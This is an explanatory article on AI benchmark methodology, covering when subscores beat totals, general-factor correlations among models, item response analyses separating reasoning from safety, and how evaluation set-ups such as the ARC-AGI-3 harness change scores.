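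A bad training checkpoint or an overloaded server can lower every subscore at once. Adding items does not average out this shared noise, which reduces the total's advantage. If it adds a shared error with a standard deviation of 2 points to the ten-skill benchmark, the total's standard error rises from 1.6 to 2.5, while the subscore's rises only from 5 to 5.4. At least five skills, instead of four, must then improve for the total to be more sensitive than the subscore.

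Evaluators may also be tempted to check all ten subscores and report the one that moved most. If no skill has changed and the errors are independent, that subscore will still have moved by at least two standard errors about 37% of the time. The formula applies only to a skill chosen in advance.

Even if the total score rises by six standard errors, an evaluator can't be sure whether a particular skill improved. How well the total indicates this depends on how strongly the skills are correlated, and educational testing has a standard method for estimating how well it does.

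### Haberman's criterion

Exam boards face steady demand for subscores because a teacher who knows that a pupil is weak in geometry can address it. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed guidelines for deciding when subscores are worth reporting. They compare how well the observed subscore and the observed total predict the pupil's true subscore, meaning the score without chance error. If the total predicts the true geometry score better than the observed geometry score does, the observed geometry score has no added value.

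*An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) compares two predictors of a pupil's true subscore: the observed subscore and the total score. Each is judged by the proportion by which it reduces the mean squared error of predicting the group average for everyone. For the subscore, this proportion equals its reliability, the share of the variation in pupils' scores that reflects true differences rather than chance. For the total, it equals the total's reliability multiplied by the squared correlation between the true subscore and the true total. The subscore has added value only if its proportion is larger than the total's.

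The main example is an American exam for prospective primary-school teachers, with 30 multiple-choice questions in each of four subjects. The last column shows a third predictor, a weighted average of the subscore and the total score.

| Subject | Subscore | Total | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language arts and reading | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
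| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Only the mathematics subscore passes. A candidate might score 12 in mathematics, where the average was 19.4, but have a nearly average total of 75. The prediction from the subscore multiplies its distance from the average by its reliability, 0.85, giving 19.4 + 0.85 × (12 − 19.4), or 13.1. The prediction from the total is 18.3, so anyone relying on the total would miss the weakness almost completely. The science subscore on the same exam is based on just as many questions, but the total predicts a candidate's science ability better than that subscore does.

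Both subscores of a reading test for ten- and eleven-year-olds fail the criterion. The test had 55 questions on the meaning of words and phrases and 18 on comprehension. The comprehension subscore had a reliability of 0.59. Its true variance was 2.48, the true variance of the total was 57.55, and the covariance between them was 11.34, so the squared correlation is 11.34²/(2.48 × 57.55), or 0.90. Multiplying this by the total's reliability of 0.87 gives 0.78, which is well above 0.59. The total, made up mostly of vocabulary questions, predicted comprehension better than the comprehension questions did. More comprehension questions would not necessarily have helped, because the vocabulary subscore also failed (0.85 against 0.87), even with 55 questions.

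Sinharay and colleagues describe a survey of 25 exams in use, 16 of which had no subscore with added value. Simulations in the same survey suggested that, to add value, a subscore needs roughly 20 items and a correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85, after correcting for chance error. *CASMA Research Report 33* (2022) describes the limiting case, in which every item measures the same trait, so no subset of the items can measure anything else.

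A gap between a person's scores on two short sets of questions may not reappear when they take a similar test. Sinharay and colleagues divided the teachers' exam into three short forms, each with ten mathematics and ten science questions. On one form, 384 candidates scored 8 in mathematics and 4 in science, which looks like a clear strength in mathematics. On each of the other two forms, only 68% of them did better in mathematics than in science.

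The weighted average does best in every row of the table because it uses both the subject's own questions and information from the other subjects. The awkward side effect for an AI evaluator is that a model's estimated skill in mathematics would change when its science score changed, even if its mathematics answers stayed the same. That is a reasonable tradeoff for a more accurate estimate, but it loses some of the isolation that made the narrow score attractive.

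### How closely models' skills rise together

Haberman's criterion and the *m*/√*k* formula both depend mainly on how strongly a model's performance on one skill correlates with its performance on the others. On most collections of benchmarks, the correlation is quite strong. Researchers call the dimension that the scores share a general factor, a term borrowed from the study of human intelligence.

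Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for this dimension. The method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then the weighted sum that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component captured about half the variance. It is close to a plain average, because every benchmark has a positive weight and the weights are fairly similar. Among the benchmarks with the largest weights, they range from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

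The second component was only borderline distinguishable from noise. It gave positive weights to tests of agents that operate computers and carry out office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models from Anthropic, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. An average over all the benchmarks would not show this difference. The models are from 2025 and earlier. Epoch AI filled gaps in the score table using the scores of the most similar models, which probably makes the data look somewhat tidier than they are.

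Epoch AI offers two explanations for the first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only improve that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and must be improved separately, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

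In a deep world, *m* is always close to *k*, so the total of an existing benchmark will nearly always be more sensitive than a subscore. In a contingent world, *m* depends on what the developer spent money on. A new flagship model may improve at everything, while a version trained further on one kind of task may improve only at that. An evaluator comparing such a version with its predecessor would do better to look at the subscore.

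In other analyses, the first dimension is even more dominant. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance in scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) used a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, with 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The largest of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, the variation that the benchmarks share.

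In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, including long-document comprehension, instruction following and graduate-level reasoning. Two of the models had almost identical ratings on Chatbot Arena (1322 and 1316), where people vote for the better of two answers, but quite different profiles across the eight factors. Zhu found only one factor, partly because of a much stricter rule for how many to keep. Maimon and colleagues added factors until these explained 85% of the variance, while Zhu kept only factors larger than those found in random data of the same size.

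A strict rule can miss smaller differences that are real. Zhu also predicted each model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the other eleven. For four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work, a plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation and a three-factor summary explained 81%. This small improvement reversed when Zhu switched from linear prediction methods to decision trees, which fitted worse overall. Taken at face value, the linear results suggest that an average explains most of the variation in models' scores on a new benchmark but misses some information about specific skills.

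### Twenty categories with one dimension, one category with many

Benchmark designers often list categories as evidence of breadth. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) examined how many different ways each of 22 benchmarks ranks models. For each benchmark, they tabulated which models passed which items, subtracted each item's average pass rate to remove the effect of difficulty, and split the remaining variation into components. The effective dimensionality is 1/(λ₁² + λ₂² + …), where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the components' shares of that variation. It equals 1 if a single component accounts for all the variation and *K* if *K* components have equal shares.

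The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can call software tools correctly, has 20 categories. Its effective dimensionality across 109 models was 1.5, mainly because one component held 81% of the variation (1/0.81² is about 1.5). BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 practical Python tasks with no categories, had an effective dimensionality of 29. So a benchmark that looks like a test of a single skill can be much more varied than one that looks broad, whose categories may all rank models in nearly the same way.

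But much of the figure of 29 reflects random noise, which also spreads variation over many components. A table of coin flips with the same number of tasks and models would have an effective dimensionality of about 135. When Sha and Zhao compared BigCodeBench with shuffled versions of its own results, only eight or nine components stood out from chance, and only two or three reappeared when they split the models into halves. BigCodeBench still has more dimensions than the function-calling benchmark, but the difference is closer to three against one than to 29 against 1.5.

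Topics explained little of the variety among BigCodeBench's tasks. A hundred tasks that all used pandas, a library for handling tables of data, had an effective dimensionality of about 18, compared with about 19 for a hundred tasks drawn from seven libraries. Sorting the tasks by library would therefore produce subscores that are each about as mixed as the total.

The function-calling benchmark has the opposite problem. Its simple Python, Java and JavaScript categories rank models so similarly (with correlations up to 0.84) that reporting them separately mostly adds noise. Some subscores can still be useful even when a benchmark has low effective dimensionality. One category uses examples from real users to test whether a model recognises that none of the available tools is relevant to a request. Scores on it tended to fall as scores on most other categories rose, a pattern that the total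 hides and a separate score would reveal.

High correlations between whole benchmarks can also hide differences that appear in the answers to individual items. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), total scores on a test of when models refuse requests correlated at 0.50 with total scores on questions from the American law-school entrance exam, but two separate traits fitted the pattern of individual answers better than one shared trait. Two different skills can rise together across models, as height and vocabulary do in children.

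### Why a mixed group of models exaggerates the general factor

Height and vocabulary are correlated in children because both increase with age. Among ten-year-olds, the correlation mostly disappears. Language models are similar, with size and release date in place of age. Late models are better than early ones at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate across a group that includes both.

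The correlation between two skills can depend heavily on which models are compared. Suppose a model's score for each skill is its general strength plus a strength specific to that skill. If general strength varies between models with standard deviation *G* and each specific strength with standard deviation *S*, the correlation between any two skills is *G*²/(*G*² + *S*²). In a group that ranges from tiny models to the best available, *G* might be 15 points and *S* 5 points, which gives a correlation of 0.9. In a group of close competitors, *S* might still be 5 points but *G* only 5, which gives a correlation of 0.5.

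Several studies have tried to measure this by removing the effect of size or date. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns analysed 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. One factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and a model's score on that factor correlated with its number of parameters (*R*² of 0.474). When Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated.

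Kearns's further claim, that the general factor is an illusion, is too strong. It rests on a revised analysis that included size and produced two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the common variance, instead of one. But that analysis also put the scores on a different scale, to allow for guessing and for the way scores flatten near 100%. Using the new scale without size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%, so the change of scale seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The fall from 0.64 to 0.48 is better evidence about size, and it leaves a good deal of correlation that size does not explain.

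Developers of leading models rarely publish parameter counts, so studies of those models use release dates. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first component of five well-known benchmarks explained 90% of the variance across 19 models, and 77% after removing a straight-line trend over time. Zhu found a drop from 74.5% to 59.6% on the larger leaderboard. Both estimates are imprecise, and Zhu's 95% interval for the drop runs from −5 to 33 points, which is compatible with no drop. Krakauer also reports that the first component's share fell from 92% to 64% on a set of four benchmarks after reasoning models arrived in late 2024, but the later figure comes from only four models.

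*BenchScope* reports the most extreme example. Across 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, correlated at about +0.5 with scores on MuSR, which asks questions about long stories such as murder mysteries. In a subset of 188 better-known models, the correlation was −0.64. If two tests have a correlation of *ρ*, no weighted average of their scores can correlate with both at more than √((1 + *ρ*)/2). That limit is 0.87 in the full group and 0.42 in the subset, where an average would be a weak indicator of either score.

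Sha and Zhao attribute the change of sign largely to model size, but their own figures don't support this. After controlling for size, the correlation was almost unchanged in the subset, at −0.63, and still positive in the full group, at 0.32. Something else about how the 188 models came to be in the subset must be responsible. For example, if models become well known by being outstanding at one particular thing, a group of well-known models will show trade-offs that are absent from models in general. The example shows that a correlation from one group of models can be badly wrong for another.

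Correlations between benchmarks can stay strong even among models of similar strength. Sha and Zhao also sorted the leaderboard by overall score and looked at 500 models at a time. The effective dimensionality of the six benchmarks was 2.65 for the weakest models, fell to 1.40 in the upper middle and rose to 2.52 for the strongest. The upper-middle models differed along little more than one dimension, even though their overall scores were close. Sha and Zhao suggest that these models were mostly incremental improvements on one another, while those at the top came from developers with different training methods. The strongest models on the leaderboard were open models, well behind the best commercial models of the time.

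The trend over time doesn't always need correcting. As Zhu points out, later models really are better, and someone who wants to know how fast AI is improving overall should leave the trend in. But it misleads someone who wants to know which of this month's models is best at a particular job, or whether a change to a model has improved one skill.

Applying Haberman's criterion to the ten-skill benchmark from earlier shows how much the choice of group matters. Each subscore has 100 items and a standard error of 5 points. In the mixed group, with *G* at 15 points and *S* at 5, the subscore reduces the squared error by 91% and the total by 90%, so an evaluator could drop the subscores without losing much. Among close competitors, with *G* at 5 points, both predict less well, but the total's reduction falls much more, to 50%, compared with 67% for the subscore.

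That result depends on the models having specific strengths large enough for 100 items to detect. If *S* were only 2 points among the close competitors, the total would again be the better predictor, at 0.80 against 0.54, and the skill would need a longer test. An evaluator can estimate these quantities from existing scores if those scores come from models similar to the ones being compared. Correlations from a public leaderboard that spans several years and a hundredfold range of model sizes will usually make subscores look less useful than they are.

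## What else a test measures besides the skill it names

A subscore can have a small standard error and still mislead if its label is wrong. Suppose a test of social bias mostly separates models that follow a story well from models that don't. Adding more items of the same kind would make the test a more precise measure of reading comprehension, but it still wouldn't show which models rely on stereotypes.

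### When a reader can interpret a score

A score is interpretable if a reader who sees it change can say what must have changed in the model. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a case where the reader can't. It takes FrontierMath as a set of 300 problems, so a jump of 20 points means that a model solves 60 more of them. The same jump could come from a new training method that made the model better at mathematics in general, or from the model picking up a single technique that all 60 problems required. To find out which happened, someone has to look at the newly solved problems. The essay argues that the benchmark is then no longer a measuring scale, only a collection of useful test cases.

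Testing theorists distinguish two ways a test can fail to match the skill it names. The score may depend on things irrelevant to the skill, or the items may leave out part of the skill. A driving test given in a language the learner barely speaks partly measures language ability, while one held entirely in an empty car park leaves out most of driving. Omissions matter mainly when someone uses the score to predict performance on a whole job, whereas irrelevant influences affect any interpretation of the score.

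Nobody can call an influence on a test score irrelevant without a definition of the skill being tested, and many benchmarks lack one. In their Oxford-led review of 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues found that roughly half test abstract phenomena such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness" without a clear, uncontested definition. Only half come with a justification for the claim that they measure what they are supposed to. If a benchmark's designers don't define reasoning, nobody can settle whether the chemistry knowledge a question requires is a confound or part of the target.

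The same review found that 38% of benchmarks reuse older benchmarks or exams, which makes it more likely that a model has memorised some of the answers. Only 16% used statistical tests, so readers of the others often can't tell whether a difference in score is more than chance. These findings describe what designers wrote down, and a benchmark with no stated definition may still measure something well, though its users have to find out what it measures by other means.

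### Which models get which questions right

One such method is to look for patterns in the answers. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), used the results of 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. Six of the benchmarks are used to test general reasoning. The other ten come from the safety tests that Ai2 assembled for its Olmo 3 models.

BenchMIRT extends item response theory by giving each model several abilities instead of one, and each question a separate sensitivity to each ability. With two abilities, the probability of a correct answer is σ(*a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ − *b*), where *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the model's abilities, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the question's sensitivities to them, and *b* sets its difficulty. If *a*₁ = 1.5, *a*₂ = 0.2 and *b* = 0, a model at zero on both abilities has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Raising the first ability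 by one unit increases that chance to 82%, but raising only the second by one unit increases it to 55%. The question therefore mostly tests the first ability, even if it is labeled as a test of the second.

The method starts without labels for the abilities. A program adjusts the abilities and the question parameters together until they reproduce the observed pattern of right and wrong answers as closely as possible. If the models that succeed on one question also tend to succeed on another, the two questions will depend on the same ability. The researchers then name each ability based on which benchmarks go with it. Ai2 found two dominant dimensions, which it called general reasoning and safety, and found the same two each time it repeated the analysis from scratch.

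A simpler approach is to estimate one ability per benchmark and then correlate the estimates. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) did this for 134 models and eight benchmarks, and states the assumption that no item depends on two abilities. If answers to a question about harm also depended on truthfulness, the benchmark's single ability estimate would blend the two and could distort everything calculated from it. BenchMIRT doesn't need that assumption because it lets one question depend on both abilities.

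The table shows how strongly scores on ten of the benchmarks correlate with the two abilities.

| Benchmark | Used to measure | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| GPQA | reasoning | 0.81 | −0.12 |
| MATH | reasoning | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| StrongReject | safety | −0.16 | −0.84 |
| HarmBench | safety | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | safety | 0.14 | −0.90 |
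| XSTest | safety | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| ToxiGen | safety | 0.40 | −0.32 |
| BBQ | safety | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | safety | −0.89 | 0.21 |

(The minus signs in the safety column look alarming but are harmless. Reversing a dimension and all its question parameters leaves every prediction unchanged, so its direction is arbitrary. What counts is how large a correlation is and whether two benchmarks share a sign.)

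BBQ, which is meant to test whether models fall back on social stereotypes, is the clearest mismatch between the skill a test names and what it measures. Its scores correlate at 0.85 with general reasoning and at −0.06 with safety. Squaring these correlations shows that reasoning alone accounts for about 72% of the variation in scores, and safety alone for less than 1%. By this measure, BBQ is a better indicator of general reasoning than GPQA or MATH. For example, one question about a grandson and a grandfather trying to book an Uber probes age bias, but it also requires a model to keep track of who is who and reason from the evidence in the story. A model that fails to do this can give the stereotyped answer without relying on the stereotype.

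WMDP tests for knowledge that could help someone misuse a biological agent or break into a computer system, and models score higher when they refuse or fail to supply it. Stronger models therefore score lower, with a correlation of −0.89 between capability and score. A higher score after a developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model is hard to interpret, because the score should rise whether the removal worked or the procedure only made the model less capable overall.

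In two other benchmarks, some questions measure a different ability from the rest. HarmBench consists of harmful requests that a model should refuse, such as writing a phishing email, and most of them measure safety, as intended. Its copyright questions, which include requests for song lyrics, reflect general reasoning more than safety, perhaps because a model can't reproduce lyrics it doesn't remember, even if it doesn't refuse. WildJailbreak mixes harmful prompts, which measure safety, with harmless ones, which are meant to detect excessive refusal but reflect reasoning. Only 250 of its 2,250 items are harmless, so if every item counts equally, a model that refused everything would score 89%. XSTest has an even split of harmful and harmless prompts, and its score is also split between safety and reasoning.

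### How far to trust the two dimensions

BenchMIRT correctly predicted whether a model would get an unseen question right in 79% of cases, compared with 70% when assuming that a model does about as well on each question as on the benchmark overall. The extra parameters therefore capture something real about the questions. But the plain average was slightly better at ranking models by their performance on held-out questions. Separating the abilities helps explain the ranking, but it doesn't help an evaluator who only wants to know which model will do best on more questions of the same kind.

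Ai2 also found that the most informative 10% of the questions gave nearly the same ranking of models on each ability as the full set. It chose those questions using estimates from the same 16 benchmarks, so the result may make the method look better than it is, much as choosing MMLU's best subjects did. Ai2 warns that a developer could use the same estimates to remove the most revealing safety questions and pass the weakened test.

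All the models date from March 2025 or earlier, so some of the mismatches may have faded since. If every current model can follow the story about the Uber, that skill no longer explains differences in their BBQ scores. The remaining differences may have more to do with bias, but they may also be too small to measure. ToxiGen scores, which already averaged 92% across the 100 models, correlate only weakly with either ability.

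The number of dimensions is a more basic limit. The analysis found safety and reasoning in a collection of safety tests and reasoning tests, and another collection could produce other abilities. *ADELE technical blog* describes earlier studies that found one, two or three underlying abilities, and attributes the disagreement mainly to changing groups of models and to sets of benchmarks that covered too little. With only two dimensions available, MATH counts as "aligned" because it goes with reasoning, which can't show whether it tests mathematics. HarmBench as a whole also counts as aligned with safety, yet *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), which analyses only HarmBench, favours a three-factor model.

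BenchMIRT detects which questions the same models tend to get right, but two skills can rise together without depending on each other. If developers of stronger models also trained them more carefully against stereotypes, BBQ scores would rise with reasoning ability even if the questions required no reasoning. The Uber example suggests that this isn't the full explanation, but one example can't show how much of the 0.85 comes from the reasoning the questions require. Two other methods come closer to measuring this.

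### Reading the questions and damaging the model

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* introduces ADeLe, a method that rates the demands of each test question on 18 scales. These cover abilities such as attention, quantitative reasoning and modelling what other people think, as well as several kinds of knowledge. A language model assigns the ratings, using a written rubric for each scale. An exam meant to test logical reasoning might also get high ratings for specialist knowledge, in which case a low score could mean poor logic or a gap in knowledge.

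Because the ratings describe the questions, they avoid the main weakness of correlations, which change with the group of models tested. An evaluator can also use the ratings to describe a model, by finding the level of demand on each scale at which the model's success rate falls to one half and reporting that level as its ability. The resulting profile of 18 numbers shows which abilities have changed.

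A demand is not a confound if all the models being compared meet it equally well. The ratings can identify demands that could separate models, but the models' answers are needed to see which ones do, so the two methods work better together than either does alone. The ratings also cover only the demands on the list of scales, so a profile will miss any demand that nobody thought to include.

*Benchmark Profiling*, a paper from EMNLP 2025, tests which abilities a benchmark depends on by disabling parts of a model. For each of ten abilities, the researchers look for the parameters that matter most to it, disable them, and measure how far the model's benchmark score falls. If disabling the parameters for one ability ruins the score and disabling the others makes no difference, the benchmark depends on that one ability. In tests of three models on ten widely used benchmarks, most benchmarks drew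 on several abilities, and benchmarks with similar labels depended on different mixtures.

This is more direct evidence of cause than a correlation between scores. But parameters in a language model usually serve more than one purpose, so an attempt to disable logical reasoning may also damage reading, and that damage could explain some of the apparent mixture of skills. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because analyses of item ratings and answer patterns, which have quite different weaknesses, also show that some benchmarks depend on more than the skill they name.

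### Averages that lean on one subject

An averaged benchmark can be hard to interpret even if every item is clean. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) examined how evenly models perform across the subdomains of 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and found that in some, one subdomain has a disproportionate influence on the total. ARC Easy, for example, has so many biology questions that they overshadow physics, chemistry and geography, though a reader would probably assume from its science label that the sciences count about equally.

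Suppose 60% of the items in a science test are biology and 10% are physics. A gain of 5 points in biology raises the total by 3 points, and so does a gain of 30 points in physics. Someone who sees only the total can't tell a small gain in one subject from a large gain in another, though biology is the better guess because it has more items. The previous section's comparison of totals and subscores assumed equal groups. When the groups are unequal, the total is most sensitive to the skill with the most items and changes little with the skill that has the fewest.

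*The Flaw of Averages* recommends publishing a measure of evenness, which it calls harmony, alongside accuracy. A low value is a useful warning, but readers still need the subscores to see which subject is responsible. Unevenness is not always a fault in the benchmark, since a model that is excellent at biology and poor at physics should get uneven results on a fair science test. Its mean score would still mislead a reader who took it to describe the model's ability in both subjects.

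### The same model in two set-ups

A test's set-up can confound its results even more than its questions or the way a benchmark combines them, as results on ARC-AGI-3 show. This successor to Chollet's grid puzzles consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, infer the goal and plan. The games need only very basic prior knowledge, which removes specialist knowledge, one of the most common confounds in reasoning tests. They are therefore close to a test of how well an agent learns an unfamiliar situation.

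In July 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which was surprising because it could finish commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the failure to two features of the official scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a long history instead of truncating it, the score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

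ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar comparison by the foundation that runs the test. In its standard set-up a model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The adapted set-up preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long histories. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in both, at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
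|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With reasoning effort set to none, the model did far better in the adapted set-up than at maximum effort in the standard one. In the standard set-up, the effort setting alone changed the score by 45 points, and more effort didn't always help, since low effort did worse than none. All these scores come from a single trained model, but anyone who saw 17.5% one month and 98% the next would assume the developer had released a much better one.

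The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, however, overstates the harness's role in its headline. GPT-5.6 Sol also had its reasoning kept and its history compacted when it scored 38.3%, and GPT-6 Astra scored close to 100% under similar conditions. The two scores come from different sets of games, so they don't show exactly how much the model and the harness each contributed, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to the harness.

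The gap between set-ups was still there in November. GPT-6.2 Astra scored the 100% listed in ARC Prize's *Results* in a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's figure for the standard set-up, which is 70.3%. The choice of set-up can even decide which model is ahead. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79% in the standard set-up, almost 9 points above GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's list of results, which appears to show each model's best score, Fable 5.2 has 97.72% and is about 2 points behind.

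Whether the standard set-up introduces a confound depends on the definition of the skill. ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games using only its own notes, so in its view the test is partly meant to measure how well a model decides what to write down. OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the higher score, replies that people use its models with the two settings switched on. If a capability is what a model can do when given a fair chance, the adapted score is the better estimate of how well GPT-6.2 Astra can learn a new game. The standard score measures learning and note-taking together. Both measurements are legitimate, and ARC Prize now publishes them side by side, but a reader needs to know which one a headline refers to.

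Using the same scaffold for every model may not hold the set-up constant. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had reached OpenAI's models through an older interface, without features that Anthropic's already had. Identical code can put two models in unequal conditions if one of them learned to work with a kind of memory that the code discards.

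### Burnham's case for keeping tests narrow

In *Contra Benchmark Heterogeneity*, quoted in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, writes that people would like a benchmark to predict success at some practical task. Academic tests can do this for humans, at least in some fields, because people who do well on the test also tend to do well at the work, but nobody can rely on the same correlations in AI systems. The ideal replacement would be a full simulation of the task, which takes a lot of investment. Until then, Burnham would keep using academic-style tests but target them narrowly, "so we can keep a handle on what they measure".

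Burnham's first choice for predicting practical success is a compound task as close as possible to the real one. Burnham makes a more modest case for narrow tests than is usual, recommending them as a stopgap because people can interpret them.

BBQ illustrates the premise. Most adults can follow a short story about two people booking a car, so that ability would hardly affect their ranking, and differences in their scores would be better evidence of stereotyping. Among 100 open models, the ability to follow the story varied a great deal, and the ranking largely reflected it. The assumption that anyone taking the test can already do the easy parts holds for people, but it failed for these models.

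Burnham's premise means evaluators can't assume that correlations found in humans hold for AI systems, but they can still measure the correlations among AI systems, which are often high. Zhu, for example, could predict scores on imitations of professional work fairly well from a plain average of other benchmarks. Evaluators can learn a fair amount from this about how test scores relate to practical tasks, although an imitation of professional work is still a benchmark. These correlations depend on which models are in the group, so evaluators would have to keep measuring them as new models appear. They would need to do this less often with a narrow test if they only wanted to know about the skill it tests.

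The evidence from BenchMIRT and ARC-AGI-3 shows that scores on tests that look targeted can also depend strongly on something other than the intended skill. This was true of BBQ, which covers social bias, WMDP, which covers dangerous knowledge, and ARC-AGI-3, which was designed to exclude everything but learning and planning. Choosing a small subject and writing items about it is therefore not enough to make a score interpretable in the way Burnham wants. The evaluator also has to check what moves the score, by comparing answer patterns, rating the items' demands or running the same model in more than one set-up. This check is easier for a narrow test because there are fewer possible influences on the score to rule out, and a test like MMLU-Pro may have too many to go through.

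*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates two steps that Burnham's argument treats almost as one: from the score to what the test measures, and from what the test measures to what the reader cares about. Both steps can be fairly loose if the reader only wants to know which of two models is probably better, but they must be extremely tight to establish how much better. Narrowing a test strengthens the first step but doesn't help the second, and may well weaken it, since one skill is a smaller part of any real job than a broad mixture is. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* accepts this tradeoff, preferring weaker generalisation that can be trusted. That seems right for a developer who wants to know what a change to a model did, but a hospital choosing a model to summarise patient records might reasonably prefer a messier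 test that looks more like its own work.

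## How a test isolates one skill

A test's score can depend on skills other than the one it is named for, so the designer has to remove their influence. The most direct method is to put the other information the task requires in the prompt. For example, a test of whether a model can apply a tax rule can print the rule beside the question, so that a model doesn't lose points for not having memorised it.

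If an agent relies on other software, the evaluator can keep that software the same and change only the model. TasteVal does this by giving every model the same coding agent. Skipping this step can ruin a comparison, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. *SkillHorizon* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 18% of 50 finance tasks in one agent configuration and 84% of them in another.

Evaluators can also compare items that match in all respects but one. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tests whether small coding models do worse after seeing their own failed program, or whether any extra code in the prompt distracts them. Adding the failed program lowered scores by 6.1 points. Adding a similar amount of code from correct solutions to other tasks did not lower them, which rules out length as the cause. The match is imperfect because the failed program is both wrong and about the task at hand,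 and either difference could explain the drop.

The last common method is to vary a single difficulty setting. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, give a model a written list of simple arithmetic steps and change only the number of steps, from 5 to 95. A separate setting controls how far back a step can refer to an earlier result.

### A running sum

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses all four methods to measure how many steps a language model can carry out before it makes a mistake. It divides a long task into knowledge, planning (deciding which steps to take and in what order) and execution (carrying the steps out). The test gives the model the knowledge and the plan, so it tests only execution.

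The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the evaluator sends one or more of the words. The model looks up their numbers, adds them to a running total and reports the result. If the first word is worth 46 and the second −19, the correct replies are 46 and 27. The dictionary gives the model all the knowledge it needs, and the evaluator's words set the plan, so the model never has to decide what to do next. A program generates the numbers at random, so no model can have memorised the answers.

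The study uses three measures:

- Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the model updates the total correctly at a given step, whether or not the total it started from was right.
- Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake up to a given step.
- Horizon length is the first step at which task accuracy falls below a chosen level, usually 50%.

If a model makes a mistake at the third step but gets every later update right, it fails the task from that point on, although its step accuracy recovers immediately.

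### From step accuracy to horizon length

A simple formula connects these measures if the model has the same chance *p* of getting each step right, errors at different steps are independent, and the model never recovers from a mistake. The chance of completing *H* steps is then *p* multiplied by itself *H* times, or *p*^*H*. To find the length at which the model succeeds with probability *s*, set *p*^*H* = *s*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives *H* ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), and therefore

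*H* = ln(*s*)/ln(*p*).

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

When *p* is close to 1, ln(*p*) is almost equal to −(1 − *p*), so halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. Models with step accuracies of 99%, 99.5% and 99.75% would seem to be improving more and more slowly on a test of single steps, which is the illusion in the paper's title, but each could complete tasks about twice as long as the one before.

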